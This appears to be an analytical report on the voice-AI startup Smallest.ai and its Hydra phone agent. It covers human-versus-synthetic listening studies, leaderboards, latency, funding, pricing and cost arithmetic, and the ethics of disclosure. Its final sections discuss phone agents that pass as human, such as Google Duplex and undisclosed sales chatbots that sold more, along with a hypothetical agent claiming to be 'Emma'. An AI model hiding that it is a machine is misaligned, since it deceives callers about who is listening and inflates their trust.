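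The matching test matters little for ordinary customer service, because a caller who has never heard the shop's staff has no voice to compare the agent with. Based on the Lavan results, a stock voice copied from an actor's recordings may be close to the clones, while one generated from a description may be closer to the generic voices.

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), the largest of these studies, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online game with clips from 138 systems. Players called 39% of the clips from commercial systems real, compared with 64% of the genuine recordings, which is very close to what Barrington and colleagues found.

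| Study and synthetic voices | Synthetic clips called human | Real clips called human | *d′* from these figures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices alone | 41% | 81% | 1.1 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones alone | 58% | 62% | 0.1 |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices in the mixed test | 39% | 72% | 0.9 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones in the mixed test | 70% | 72% | 0.1 |
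| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 39% | 67% | 0.7 |
| Müller and Choong, commercial systems | 39% | 64% | 0.6 |

The last column uses the pooled percentages, so it differs from the averages over individual listeners that Lavan and colleagues report.

Müller and Choong repeated the design of a 2021 study and found that people caught about as many fakes as before (71%, down from 73%) but recognized fewer real recordings (64%, down from 73%). They conclude that people have grown more suspicious of speech in general. But some of the real recordings came from collections newer than the first study, which may explain part of the drop. The test was a game played by volunteers, and it more often presented the systems whose fakes were hardest to detect. Müller also works for Resemble AI, a company that sells synthetic voices.

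Even so, real speakers failed this test about a third of the time. Some callers will mistake a human employee for a machine, so a fair test of Hydra has to allow for that.

Other results from 2026 vary. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), listeners did significantly better than chance. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used recordings of scam calls, listeners got only 37.5% right and their sensitivity was close to zero. With equal numbers of human and AI clips, zero sensitivity should give 50%, so the lower score probably reflects an uneven mix combined with the listeners' mild lean toward answering "human." The score is not evidence that the AI voices sounded more human than the people.

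Practice helps only a little. In Müller and Choong's game, which revealed the answer after each clip, accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among people who had played more than 15 rounds. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 30 Mandarin speakers heard about 12 minutes of stories labeled to show which voices were AI. Afterward, their brain responses to human and AI speech differed more within a tenth of a second of the sound, but they became only slightly better at telling the two apart.

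Nearly all such tests use short, separate sentences, according to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), a review of the field. Changes in a voice's accent or identity are harder to notice in short clips. Callers have minutes to notice them on a support call, but phone lines remove some of the high frequencies in which faults might be audible.

### Ratings and rankings

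Vendors more often publish a mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings of clips on a scale of 1 to 5. In a press release carried by The Week as *Smallest.ai launches Lightning V3 a new text-to-speech model* (2026), Smallest.ai claimed a score of 3.89 for conversational speech, ahead of models from OpenAI, Cartesia and ElevenLabs. That score cannot show how a person reading the same lines would have rated. A high naturalness rating also doesn't mean that a voice passes for human, because in some tests listeners have rated synthetic speech as more natural than recordings of people. Design Arena's *Audio Realism Benchmark* describes the five-point score as saturated, meaning that modern systems cluster near the top.

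Smallest AI describes its tests of the newer Lightning v3.1 and v3.1 Pro as a "head-to-head listener evaluation," but a language model scored the 1,088 samples. In Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026), the voice AI company Hume reports that speech-capable language models agreed with trained human raters most on clear-cut matters such as pronunciation, and least on open-ended ones such as whether a voice suited an acting role or kept a consistent identity. Whether a voice sounds like a person is closer to an open-ended question.

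Preference rankings do use people. In Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard*, visitors hear two unnamed systems read the same text and choose the one that sounds more natural. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* explains that a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning pairwise choices into a ranking, then fits the ratings to the votes. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that listeners prefer system A to system B depends only on the difference between their ratings, *R*:

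*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

The July version of Lightning V3.1 Pro did rank eighth among the leaderboard's 92 models in early August 2026, with a rating of 1,190 and a likely range of fourth to ninth. The leader, Simba 3.2, had 1,229, so listeners would have preferred it to the July Pro about 56% of the time. The June version of Pro ranked 16th. Standard Lightning v3.1 ranked 66th with 1,021, and listeners would have preferred the July Pro to it about 73% of the time.

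That ranking is months old. By November, Eleven v4 led with a rating of 1,341, according to Artificial Analysis' *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models*. If Lightning V3.1 Pro kept its summer rating, listeners would choose Eleven v4 over it about 70% of the time. Several other models have also come out since, so Lightning may no longer rank eighth.

Even first place on the leaderboard would not prove that a voice passes for human. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 500 points to every model would leave its predictions unchanged, and the leaderboard includes no human recording for comparison. The same ranking could result whether everyone recognizes all 92 voices as synthetic or nobody recognizes the winner as synthetic.

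Vapi, which sells tools for building voice agents, includes recordings of real people in its ranking of voice models. Listeners hear two voices and choose the one that sounds more human. According to Vapi's *Human*, four people each recorded the same 20 customer support lines that every model reads, and their recordings set the score of 100. In mid-October 2026, Vapi's *ElevenLabs Eleven v3* listed both Eleven v3 and Simba 3.2 at 97. Later that month, Vapi's *Smallest.ai Lightning v3.1* listed the standard Lightning model in 18th place, with a score of 44 after 1,070 votes. The model just above it scored 67.

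Vapi rescales the votes, so a score of 44 does not mean that Lightning fooled 44% of listeners. It does suggest that the standard version sounded far from human in a setting much like a support call, with the clips at phone quality. Pro may do better, because it outranked Eleven v3 on Artificial Analysis' summer leaderboard, and Eleven v3 is almost level with people on Vapi's. But Artificial Analysis uses each company's own voices and Vapi uses clones of its four speakers, so a model that does well on one may not do well on the other.

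Design Arena's *Audio Realism Bench* measures this more directly. It includes a human recording of every line, and expert native speakers choose between clips without knowing their origin, so Design Arena can count how often they choose a model over a person. On this test, 50% would be the mark to reach. The question put to listeners is also better than "Which do you prefer?", since people can like a recording for its clean sound. In a study by Askable, which runs interviews with product users, one listener called a noisy, stuttering human clip natural and a much cleaner AI clip artificial.

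### Overheard conversations

In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a spoken version of the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether people can tell it from a human in conversation. They asked 28 people from ten countries and regions to talk to nine voice systems in a recording studio, in English or Chinese, usually for 20 to 60 seconds. The systems included versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. For comparison, the researchers used conversations between people on similar topics.

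In an online game, 397 other people listened to the recordings and made 2,968 judgments about whether the second speaker was human. They called the machines human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system. They called real people human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. No system came close to the 50% that Li and colleagues had set as the pass mark.

The machines failed to pass as human even though the researchers had made the test easier for them. The researchers instructed some of the systems to play a human role, such as the speaker's mother discussing exam results, and not to reveal that they were machines. They discarded conversations in which a system revealed it anyway. They also evened out the pauses so that slow replies would not identify a machine, and left out many human conversations with interruptions, which the systems could not imitate.

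The machines were recognizable mostly by how they spoke. Their rhythm and pitch were too regular, they stressed the wrong words or none, and they seldom said "um," hedged or audibly took a breath. They sounded emotionally flat. They also agreed, apologized and thanked people too much. In an example from Li and colleagues, someone mentions a five-day trip to Korea and gets the reply "That's absolutely amazing—fantastic choice!" The systems scored almost as well as people on logic and on remembering what had come earlier in these short exchanges.

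A third set of recordings helps separate the voice from the behavior. Li and colleagues had text-to-speech models perform whole dialogues from scripts, some adapted from human conversations and others written by GPT-4o, with short pauses and background sound added. Judges thought the speaker was human in 36% of a test sample of these dialogues, compared with 16% of a sample of the real exchanges with voice systems. The comparison is loose because the text-to-speech models were not the same as the voices in the nine systems, but it suggests that a better voice alone would not have been enough to make the systems pass for human.

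It is hard to say how these results would carry over to the jacket call. The judges overheard conversations and only had to look for clues. A caller is busy with her own problem, but she can test the speaker with an odd question. A machine may also pass as human more easily on a shop's phone line than in a chat between friends, because human staff use scripts too, and callers expect them to be formal and apologize a lot.

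The nine systems Li and colleagues tested are old by now. Data collection ended in September 2025, and none of the systems was a product like GPT-Live or Hydra. People who knew AI best were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those who knew it least. As listeners get to know AI better, a system may have to keep improving just to fool the same share of callers.

Hume's benchmark, Real World VoiceEQ, is relevant to why a conversation can sound wrong even when each sentence sounds right. Hume tested more than 40 voice models and collected 785,000 human ratings of text-to-speech and 48,000 of speech-to-speech. The raters judged qualities such as expressiveness and emotional response. Hume does not describe asking them to tell a person from a machine, so a good score would not show that a model can pass for a person.

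Speech-to-speech models varied more than any other kind. Hume reports on Hugging Face that some recognized a speaker's emotion very well but failed to respond naturally to it. Others could process the audio but relied largely on the words. Hume gives the example of a bank's agent that asks about a suspicious payment and may miss the doubt in a slow "yes." Hydra may therefore miss such cues even though it has direct access to the sound.

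Hume also found that no text-to-speech setup ranked in the top five on all eight groups of abilities it measured. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), the technical paper on the benchmark, concludes that a profile of separate abilities describes a voice system better than one total score.

### The pause before the reply

Li and colleagues removed timing from their test, but a caller would still notice it. The best-known measurements of human timing come from Stivers and colleagues' 2009 paper, *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*. They timed answers to yes-or-no questions in video recordings of informal conversation in ten languages, including English, Japanese and several spoken in small rural communities. The average gap was about 200 milliseconds. Averages by language ranged from almost nothing in Japanese to nearly half a second in Danish.

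Hydra's median delay of 864 milliseconds on turns without a tool call is about four times the overall human average and almost twice the Danish average. The comparison is rough because it sets a median against averages, and because friends answering yes-or-no questions have an easier job than a support agent. But a simple "yes, that's right" on a support call is much the same kind of turn, and the difference should be easy to hear there.

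People can reply within 200 milliseconds in conversation because they prepare early, as Smallest.ai's position paper points out, and predict from grammar, meaning and rhythm when the other speaker will finish. They would take longer if they waited for silence before thinking, since people in laboratory experiments need around 600 milliseconds just to begin naming a simple picture. If the agent asks, "Shall I send the return label to your email?", the caller knows her answer before the last word and only has to judge when to start speaking.

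Hydra's median neither confirms nor rules out Smallest.ai's claim that the model also prepares replies while the caller speaks, because Hydra may prepare a reply early and then wait to be sure the caller has finished.

A phone line adds delay whether the speaker is a person or a machine. Equipment has to cut speech into packets, send them across one or more networks and hold them briefly at the other end so that late packets don't leave holes in the sound. Twilio's targets allow about 230 milliseconds for this. Adding that to both figures means a caller waits roughly 430 milliseconds for a person to reply and 1,100 for Hydra. The wait for Hydra is then about two and a half times as long as the wait for a person, down from four times, but the difference is still about two-thirds of a second.

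A late answer can also change what the words seem to mean. Stivers and colleagues found that people confirmed something faster than they denied it, so a "yes" after a long pause may sound reluctant. But callers wouldn't expect a clerk to find an order in 200 milliseconds. Hydra averages 1.6 seconds on turns with a tool call, which is probably faster than most people could type the order number, so an agent trying to pass for human might have to slow down on those turns.

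### Testing Hydra against a person

Neither Hydra's product page nor Smallest AI's published voice benchmarks include a test in which people tried to tell the company's system from a person. Joining the Speech Agent Arena would not provide one, because participants there choose between two machines. The studies of voice clones tested other companies' voices, one sentence at a time.

A suitable test would use ordinary phone lines and calls several minutes long. Each volunteer would try to return an item or change a booking, and software would connect them at random to Hydra or to a trained employee with the same instructions and database. Afterward, the volunteers would say which they had spoken to. They would have to know that some of the agents were machines, which would make them more suspicious than real customers on both kinds of call.

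Such a test need not be large. If callers judged employees to be human in 70% of calls and Hydra in 60%, about 350 calls of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a five-point shortfall would take nearly 1,400 calls of each kind. Smallest.ai reports handling more than a billion minutes of calls, so it should easily be able to run a test of that size.

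## Whether a company with $21 million can compete

A listening test of a few hundred calls would cost Smallest.ai little, but training and running four kinds of model costs much more, and most of its rivals have more money to spend on it. ElevenLabs, the richest voice AI specialist, raised $500 million in February, according to Reuters' *ElevenLabs secures $11 billion valuation in latest funding round* (2026). eWeek's *Voice AI Startup ElevenLabs Raises $500M at $11B Valuation* (2026) puts the company's total since 2022 at $781 million, about 37 times what Smallest.ai has raised.

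| Company | Round | Date | Total raised, where reported |
|---|---|---|---:|
| ElevenLabs | $500 million, Series D | February 2026 | $781 million |
| Cartesia | $64 million, Series A | March 2025 | $91 million |
| Fish Audio | $52 million, seed | July 2026 | |
| Bland | $50 million, Series C | June 2026 | over $100 million |
| Phonic | $27.5 million | October 2026 | |
| Smallest.ai | $13 million, Series A | July 2026 | $21 million |
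| Boson AI | | by July 2026 | $70 million |

The Cartesia figures come from *Cartesia, voice AI startup, raises $64 million Series A* (Garfinkle, 2025) and may leave out later rounds. *Fish Audio raises $52m to give voice AI away & charge enterprises* (Dina, 2026) puts Fish Audio's seed round at $52 million, while TechCrunch's headline gave $50 million. Either figure is about four times the size of Smallest.ai's Series A.

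ElevenLabs has pulled further ahead since February. Bloomberg's *Jamie Foxx, Squid Game Creator Invest in AI Startup ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that more investors joined the round in May, apparently bringing it to more than $550 million. In September, employees sold $300 million of their shares at a price that valued the company at $22 billion. Sacra, which researches private companies, notes that this money went to the employees, not to the company.

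These companies have different costs. ElevenLabs, Cartesia, Fish Audio, Phonic and Boson AI train speech models, which takes researchers and a lot of computing. Retell AI builds phone agents on other suppliers' models and avoids most of that expense. Sacra's *Retell AI* lists only $4.6 million in funding for the company, yet estimates that its annualized revenue had reached $100 million by the end of October 2026. Bland and Smallest.ai build both the models and the agents.

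Retell grew quickly on very little capital, but it did so by skipping the work that Smallest.ai considers its main advantage. Phonic is a better precedent. Its models lead the Artificial Analysis index, and its October round was only about twice the size of Smallest.ai's Series A. A small laboratory can evidently build a leading speech model, but it is less clear whether it can also maintain three other models and a sales force.

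### The investors' case

Investors have three main reasons to think that Smallest.ai doesn't need a large budget: small models are cheap to run, using one supplier saves customers integration work, and some customers want the software on their own machines.

Entrepreneur India reports that Lightning needs less than one gigabyte of a graphics chip's memory. A model that small can lower running costs by sharing a chip with other models or running on a cheaper one. Whether Hydra shares this advantage is less clear, because its size is unknown and a full-duplex model has to keep working while the caller talks. *How an ex-AWS scientist plans to take on OpenAI and Meta* (Herrera, 2026) lists heavier use of graphics chips among the drawbacks of full-duplex audio. Other companies also compete on low cost. Boson AI says its models cost a tenth as much as its competitors', and in October 2026 Scaled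 Cognition entered customer service with a voice model that *Scaled Cognition targets customer service with low-cost voice model* (Gillin, 2026) presents as another cheap alternative.

Bland has made a stricter version of the same bet on a single supplier. *Voice AI startup Bland raises $50 million* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that Bland runs only its own models and won't let customers connect one from OpenAI or Anthropic. More than 250 enterprise customers have accepted this arrangement, and Bland handles over 3.5 million calls a week.

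Smallest.ai's price list fits the argument less well, because only enterprise customers can get the complete in-house set that Ashish Kakran praised when he explained Seligman's investment. Smallest AI's *Pricing that scales with you* offers pay-as-you-go customers three OpenAI language models and marks Electron as not accessible to them. The only speech-to-speech models it prices are also OpenAI's. On its homepage, *Voice AI Platform*, the company claims that Electron outperforms GPT-4.1, which is one of the models pay-as-you-go customers can buy.

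### Tenstorrent and the on-premises market

A bank or hospital may not want to send recordings of its callers to outside servers. Smallest.ai offers enterprise customers on-premises versions of Pulse and Lightning, and in October 2026 it announced a partnership with the AI chip maker Tenstorrent. According to Design & Reuse's *Tenstorrent and Smallest.ai Partner to Bring Production-Grade Voice AI On-Prem*, Lightning V2 now runs on Tenstorrent's Galaxy Blackhole servers, with usage-based pricing and no upfront commitment. The companies had already publicized the work in May, when Design & Reuse's *Smallest.ai and Tenstorrent Partnership Democratises Voice AI* (2026) put the infrastructure saving at 3.6 times, rounded up to four in the headline.

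*Rewriting TTS Inference Economics* (Ranjith, Mandloi and Kamath, 2026) explains that rounding the numbers inside a model makes it smaller and faster but harms speech more than text. Lightning V2 starts with noise and refines it over many steps, so a small early error can grow into a ringing sound or an unsteady pitch. The engineers therefore rounded most layers and kept the sensitive ones precise. They spent more than a month finding one layer that looked perfect on the usual numerical checks but still spoiled the audio.

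They then compared Tenstorrent's cards with the L40S, an Nvidia graphics card:

| Card | Price | Five-second replies generated per second | Price per reply per second | Saving over the L40S |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nvidia L40S | $9,000 | 10 | $900 | |
| Tenstorrent P150 | $1,400 | 4 | $350 | 2.6 times |
| Tenstorrent P100 | $1,000 | 4 | $250 | 3.6 times |

Ranjith and colleagues inferred the larger saving by measuring the speed of the P150 and assuming that the cheaper P100 would match it, since Lightning V2 uses only one chip at a time. Their measurements support only a 2.6-fold saving, which covers just the purchase price of the cards.

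The October product uses neither card. AI-Radar's *Tenstorrent Launches Galaxy Blackhole AI Servers for On-Premise Deployments* lists a Galaxy server at $110,000 for 32 accelerators, or about $3,400 each. If each performs like a P150, the server costs about $860 per reply per second, only slightly less than the L40S. The comparison is a little unfair to Tenstorrent, because its price covers a complete server and the Nvidia price covers only the cards. Even so, most of the fourfold saving seems to disappear at list prices. A Galaxy buyer also pays for the fast connection between chips, which Lightning V2 doesn't use. A customer on usage-based pricing might never pay for the hardware directly, but the companies have not published the rate.

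In Ranjith and colleagues' results, the rounding also lowered an automatic quality score slightly, from 3.87 to 3.80, although they write in their summary that there was no measurable degradation.

The bigger limitation for a bank is that the partnership covers only Lightning V2, which turns text into speech. A bank that wants to keep all caller data on its premises must also run a speech-to-text model and a language model there. Hydra, the model meant to set Smallest.ai apart, is available only through the company's servers. Smallest.ai's developer documentation also lists Lightning V2 as deprecated. According to the paper, Lightning V3.1 will move to Tenstorrent next, but the company scheduled that version for retirement on November 30.

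The partnership is reasonable evidence that Smallest.ai can fit a speech model to unusual hardware, but weak evidence that regulated customers are buying. The October announcement lists financial services, telecom and healthcare as markets without naming a customer in any of them. Rivals are after the same buyers. Boson AI lets customers run its systems in their own data centers, and Bland offers a self-hosted version.

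### Large platforms and free models

OpenAI, Google, xAI and Amazon all sell real-time voice alongside many other services. A retailer that already uses Amazon's cloud can add Amazon's Nova Sonic without finding a new supplier, and Amazon doesn't depend on voice for its income. Smallest.ai depends on Amazon for distribution, selling its agents through Amazon's online marketplace, and it resells models from another of the four companies.

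Companies that give models away also put pressure on prices. Fish Audio has released three of its five models openly and charges businesses for guaranteed speed and uptime. By July 2026 it had reached $21 million in annual recurring revenue, the same amount Smallest.ai has raised in total. Mistral AI's *Voxtral Transcribe 2* lists live transcription at $0.006 a minute and offers the same model as a free download. Smallest AI's *Built for your industry* lists live transcription with Pulse at about $0.008 a minute.

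Smallest.ai sells a complete set of products, so it has to keep up with competitors in all of them. Pulse competes with Mistral, Lightning with ElevenLabs and Fish Audio, Electron with every maker of small language models, and Hydra with Phonic and the large platforms. Divided evenly, 60 employees would come to 15 for each model, with none left for sales or support. If one model falls behind, a customer with a chained system can replace it, and each replacement weakens the case for buying everything from Smallest.ai.

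ElevenLabs is also expanding in India, Smallest.ai's home market. India is now ElevenLabs' second-largest market, with more than 250 business customers, according to *India becomes ElevenLabs' second-largest market as voice AI push accelerates* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). ElevenLabs' agents already answer support calls for two large financial companies, Revolut and Klarna.

### The price of a minute

Suppliers include different things in the price of a call, so their prices can be compared only after checking what each one covers. The prices below come from the suppliers' own pages, except Retell AI's, taken from Sacra's *Retell AI at $60M/year up 650% YoY*. The phone line may cost extra.

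| Product | Price per minute | What it covers |
|---|---:|---|
| Smallest.ai, pay as you go | $0.09–$0.21 | An agent, depending on the models chosen |
| Smallest.ai, monthly plan on AWS | $0.12 | An agent, up to 16,667 minutes |
| Smallest.ai, enterprise | from $0.05 | An agent, at a negotiated price |
| OpenAI Realtime through Smallest.ai | about $0.11 | Speech-to-speech model and hosting |
| OpenAI Realtime Mini through Smallest.ai | about $0.03 | Speech-to-speech model and hosting |
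| LiveKit | about $0.06 | Hosting and models, beyond the monthly allowance |
| Retell AI | $0.055 plus models | The platform alone |
| Agora | $0.0265 | Audio connection and speech-to-text |

The LiveKit figure combines its $0.01 hosting charge with its estimate that $50 of model credit lasts about 1,000 minutes. Smallest.ai charges about $0.019 for hosting and speech-to-text, less than Agora charges for roughly the same services. But its pay-as-you-go agents are not especially cheap overall. Smallest AI's *Subscription & Plans* says only that the enterprise price can go "as low as" $0.05.

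Hydra is missing from the table because Smallest.ai gives its price only on request, so buyers can't tell without asking whether the new design costs less than the chain it is supposed to replace. When customers choose OpenAI's speech-to-speech models instead, Smallest.ai passes on OpenAI's price without a markup and charges one cent a minute for hosting.

Text-to-speech is the most expensive part of the company's chained agent. With GPT-4.1, the listed parts add up to about $0.154 a minute, including $0.09 for text-to-speech. Yet the company sells Lightning V3.1 separately for about $0.025 per 1,000 characters. A minute of speech is about 150 words, or roughly 900 characters, so it costs a little over two cents. AWS lists a Lightning plan that comes to under two cents a minute.

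A developer could therefore buy Pulse and Lightning separately, add GPT-4.1 and LiveKit's hosting, and pay about $0.086 a minute. Pay-as-you-go customers pay Smallest.ai nearly seven cents a minute more to put the parts together. That may be good value for a business with no engineers, but a business that uses millions of minutes a month could hire several engineers with the difference.

### The cost of 100,000 calls

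Suppose the clothing shop and its sister companies receive 100,000 five-minute calls, or 500,000 minutes in total. At Smallest.ai's pay-as-you-go prices, the software would cost $45,000 to $105,000. Sacra estimates that offshore human agents cost $0.30 to $0.80 a minute, or $150,000 to $400,000 for the same calls.

Sacra concludes that Retell's customers pay 70% to 95% less per minute than they would for offshore staff. They save that much on the whole bill only if no caller needs a person afterward. The next table uses assumed prices of $0.15 a minute for software and $0.50 a minute for people. For each call the software can't finish, it counts five minutes of software and then five minutes of a person's time.

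| What happens | Software | People | Total | Saving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People take every call | $0 | $250,000 | $250,000 | |
| Software finishes every call | $75,000 | $0 | $75,000 | 70% |
| Software transfers 30% to people | $75,000 | $75,000 | $150,000 | 40% |
| Another 10% fail, and those customers call back | $75,000 | $100,000 | $175,000 | 30% |

With *s* as the price of a minute of software and *h* the price of a minute with a person, the saving is

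1 − *s*/*h* − *t* − *f*

where *t* is the share of calls transferred and *f* the share that fail and come back. Each extra percentage point of transfers or failures costs one point of savings, however cheap the software is. Halving its price to $0.075 would save as much as preventing 15 calls in every 100 from reaching a person.

If the software handed over the 30% after one minute instead of five, the last total would fall slightly, to $157,000, and the saving would rise to 37%. Failed calls could easily cost more than the table allows, because the second conversation has to cover both the original problem and whatever the software did wrong.

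At these prices, software has to finish 30% of calls by itself to break even. If Hydra cost $0.15 a minute and finished 35.6% of calls, its score on τ-Voice's simulated support calls, the saving would be about 6%. Many real calls are simpler than those tests, so a shop might do much better. But the 80% saving in the company's publicity is impossible at these prices, even if the software finishes every call. At the enterprise price of $0.05 a minute, the software would have to finish nine calls in ten to save that much.

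### How long $13 million could last

Smallest.ai has not published its spending, so any estimate of how long the Series A will last is only illustrative. A simple estimate could assume 60 employees and leave out revenue and the money left from the seed round.

If the average employee costs $60,000 a year, which might be right for a company with much of its staff in India, payroll is $3.6 million. With another $2 million for computing, the company spends $5.6 million a year and the $13 million lasts about 28 months. If the average is $150,000, closer to a company hiring mainly in the United States, payroll is $9 million. With $4 million for computing, about what Kamath said he would put into Hydra from the seed round, the money lasts a year.

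Smallest.ai may also have started spending the money early, because the round seems to have been nearly complete by March 2026. If so, under the more expensive assumption, it would need new money or substantial revenue by about spring 2027. ElevenLabs could cover the same budget for 38 years with its Series D alone.

Revenue would change this considerably. Ten million call minutes a month at $0.05 each would bring in $6 million a year, slightly more than the smaller budget, although serving those calls would use up part of that revenue.

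### The $47.5 billion forecast

Coverage of the round often cites a forecast that the voice AI market will reach $47.5 billion by 2034, which SiliconANGLE attributes to Market.US, a market research company. News Arena India puts the starting point at $2.4 billion in 2024, so the market would have to grow by nearly 35% a year for ten years to meet the forecast. At 25% a year, it would reach about $22 billion, less than half the forecast.

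The size of the market also depends on what counts as voice AI. Lazarus cites a separate projection that the market for AI in call centers will grow from about $3 billion in 2026 to $13.5 billion by 2034, or about 21% a year. That market is closer to what Smallest.ai sells. Neither article explains how the forecasters arrived at their numbers.

The same coverage says that AI handles less than 1% of the world's voice interactions. Smallest.ai blames robotic voices and slow replies. If that is right, there is much room for a better product, but companies' reluctance to adopt voice AI may also be part of the reason. Bland's chief executive, Isaiah Granet, told Lazarus that large call centers in New York were still running phone trees and had never looked into voice AI. In India, 31% of organizations had moved to limited production, but only 13% had expanded voice AI across several kinds of customer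 contact, according to a report covered in IANS's *Voice AI adoption scales up in India* (2026).

### Smallest.ai's business since July

Smallest.ai does not appear to have disclosed any revenue since the funding announcement. Its main commercial news has been the Tenstorrent partnership, newer versions of its models and Kamath's August claim of more than a billion minutes.

That claim is hard to reconcile with the press kit for the company's funding announcement, where Smallest AI says its technology handles "millions of call minutes every month." At ten million minutes a month, it would take more than eight years to reach a billion.

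The company's prices are another reason to treat the billion-minute count with caution. At $0.05 a minute, a billion minutes of complete agent calls would have brought in at least $50 million, a remarkable sum for a company raising a $13 million Series A. Transcription, at half a cent a minute, would have brought in about $5 million. If the count is accurate, most of it is probably low-priced use of single models or heavily discounted calls. Retell AI now handles more than 100 million calls a month, according to Sacra.

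## Whether a phone agent should pass for a person

If voice agents handle as many calls as Smallest.ai and Retell AI say, many people have already spoken to one, some without knowing it. Whether they know depends on how human the business makes the voice sound and whether it tells them they are talking to a machine. These are separate choices, so the clothing shop's agent could speak warmly, with natural pauses, and still introduce itself as the shop's automated assistant, or it could speak in a monotone and claim to be Emma from the returns team.

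A natural voice is useful even when callers know they are talking to a machine. Speech with the wrong stress or rhythm is tiring to follow, especially on a bad line or for someone who hears poorly. A phone line that understands ordinary talk helps people who can't easily see a screen or type. Callers who can't stand the voice will hang up or ask for a person.

A field experiment at a truck-sharing platform supports treating how human a voice agent sounds and whether it discloses that it is a machine as separate choices. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* describes how the platform's automated dispatcher phoned 11,000 truck drivers, who were randomly assigned to different versions of the call. Adding interjections and filler words raised the chance of a response by more than 5.6%, the length of the conversation by 24.9% and drivers' stated willingness to take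 the order by 10.1%. Telling drivers at the start that the caller was a machine lowered the chance of a response by about 11%. The interjections and filler words still improved results after this disclosure, so a business can get much of the benefit of a natural voice while telling people that the caller is a machine.

The same experiment shows why some people distrust natural voices. Drivers gave the dispatcher more information when it sounded more human, which *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* treats as a sign of trust. The extra information is useful for matching trucks with loads, but the same effect would be less welcome when a lender calls to find out when a borrower gets paid.

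Callers decide what to reveal and how much to believe partly based on who they think is listening. A business that lets them think an AI agent is a person keeps them from making that decision for themselves, and most seem to want to know. *AI Disclosure in Customer Service* (Gomez, 2026) cites a Twilio finding that 76% of consumers want an AI agent to identify itself at the start, while only 32% of businesses make this a priority.

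In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 Americans used a simulated AI system that answered either in text alone or in text with speech. Those who heard the speech rated the information as more accurate. A voice may therefore make a wrong answer about a refund more convincing, even when the caller knows it comes from a machine. Telling callers that they are speaking to a machine addresses consent better than it addresses misplaced trust.

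### Google Duplex and the robot voice

The first big public argument about phone agents passing for people came in May 2018, when Google played recordings at its conference of Duplex, a system that phoned businesses to make bookings. Duplex called a hair salon and a restaurant and said "um" and "mm-hmm", and the people who answered showed no sign of realizing it was software. The audience applauded, but critics objected that Google had tricked the staff. Within days the company promised to build disclosure into the product, and in later demonstrations Duplex identified itself as automated.

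The promise did not change the voice, which kept its filler words. The New York Times reported in 2019 that people placed about a quarter of Duplex calls, so a restaurant could not assume that every booking call from the service came from a machine.

In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (Schneier on Security, 2025), security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue that a spoken label is not enough and that the voice itself should sound robotic. They propose using a ring modulator, which multiplies the voice by a low, steady tone and gives it a metallic flutter. They suggest a frequency of 30 to 80 hertz and a strength of at least 20%. The BBC used a ring modulator at around 30 hertz for the Daleks, the robotic villains of *Doctor Who*. The effect takes very little computing and works in any language. It also marks even a one-second clip, whereas someone who picks up the phone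 halfway through a call would miss a label at the start.

Several readers who listened to the sample recordings thought they sounded like a bad connection, which would be especially confusing on a phone line. One found the voice grating, and another, who has some hearing loss, could barely understand the stronger version. The proposal would therefore give up some of the benefits of a natural voice, especially for some of the people who most need clear speech.

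Schneier and Raghavan accept that criminals will ignore the rule, but point out that they ignore other security standards too. One reader argued that the rule could make matters worse. If every honest company's machine buzzes, people may learn to treat a smooth voice as proof of a human, which would help a scammer with an ordinary voice model. Spoken disclosure has the same weakness, though probably less of it, because people would still regularly hear natural-sounding voices they knew were artificial.

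A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *What should the norms around AI voices be?* argues that any attempt to make people treat a machine as human is unethical because people respond instinctively to things that seem human. On that view, the truck dispatcher's filler words are wrong even after disclosure. The 2024 experiment, in which a voice raised trust, gives the argument some support. But the argument would also rule out much of what makes speech easy to follow, and for a call about returning a jacket, a short, honest introduction seems better than giving that up.

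### What happens when the machine says what it is

Disclosing that a caller is a machine can cost a business money. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues studied sales calls offering loan renewals to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. The company randomly assigned customers to human workers or a voice chatbot. INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* explains that the chatbot calls also differed in whether and when customers learned that the caller was a machine.

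When the machine did not disclose that it was a machine, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start of the call cut purchases by 79.7%, which would put its sales at about four-fifths of an inexperienced worker's. Customers who knew were curt, ended the call sooner, and thought the machine less knowledgeable and empathetic, although its abilities were the same. In Fox School of Business' *Chatbots can help improve sales* (2020), Luo attributed the reaction to a long-standing wariness of robots.

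The loss was smaller when disclosure came later in the call and when customers had earlier experience with AI. But late disclosure serves customers poorly, because it can't help them decide if they have already made up their minds.

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) report a much more encouraging result from job interviews. They worked with a recruitment firm that fills entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Of 67,056 eligible applications, the firm randomly assigned 40,103 to an interview with a voice agent called Anna AI, 13,557 to a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a choice between the two. The agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the decision.

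Of the applicants interviewed by the agent, 9.73% received job offers, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by people, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants the agent interviewed were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay in it for at least a month.

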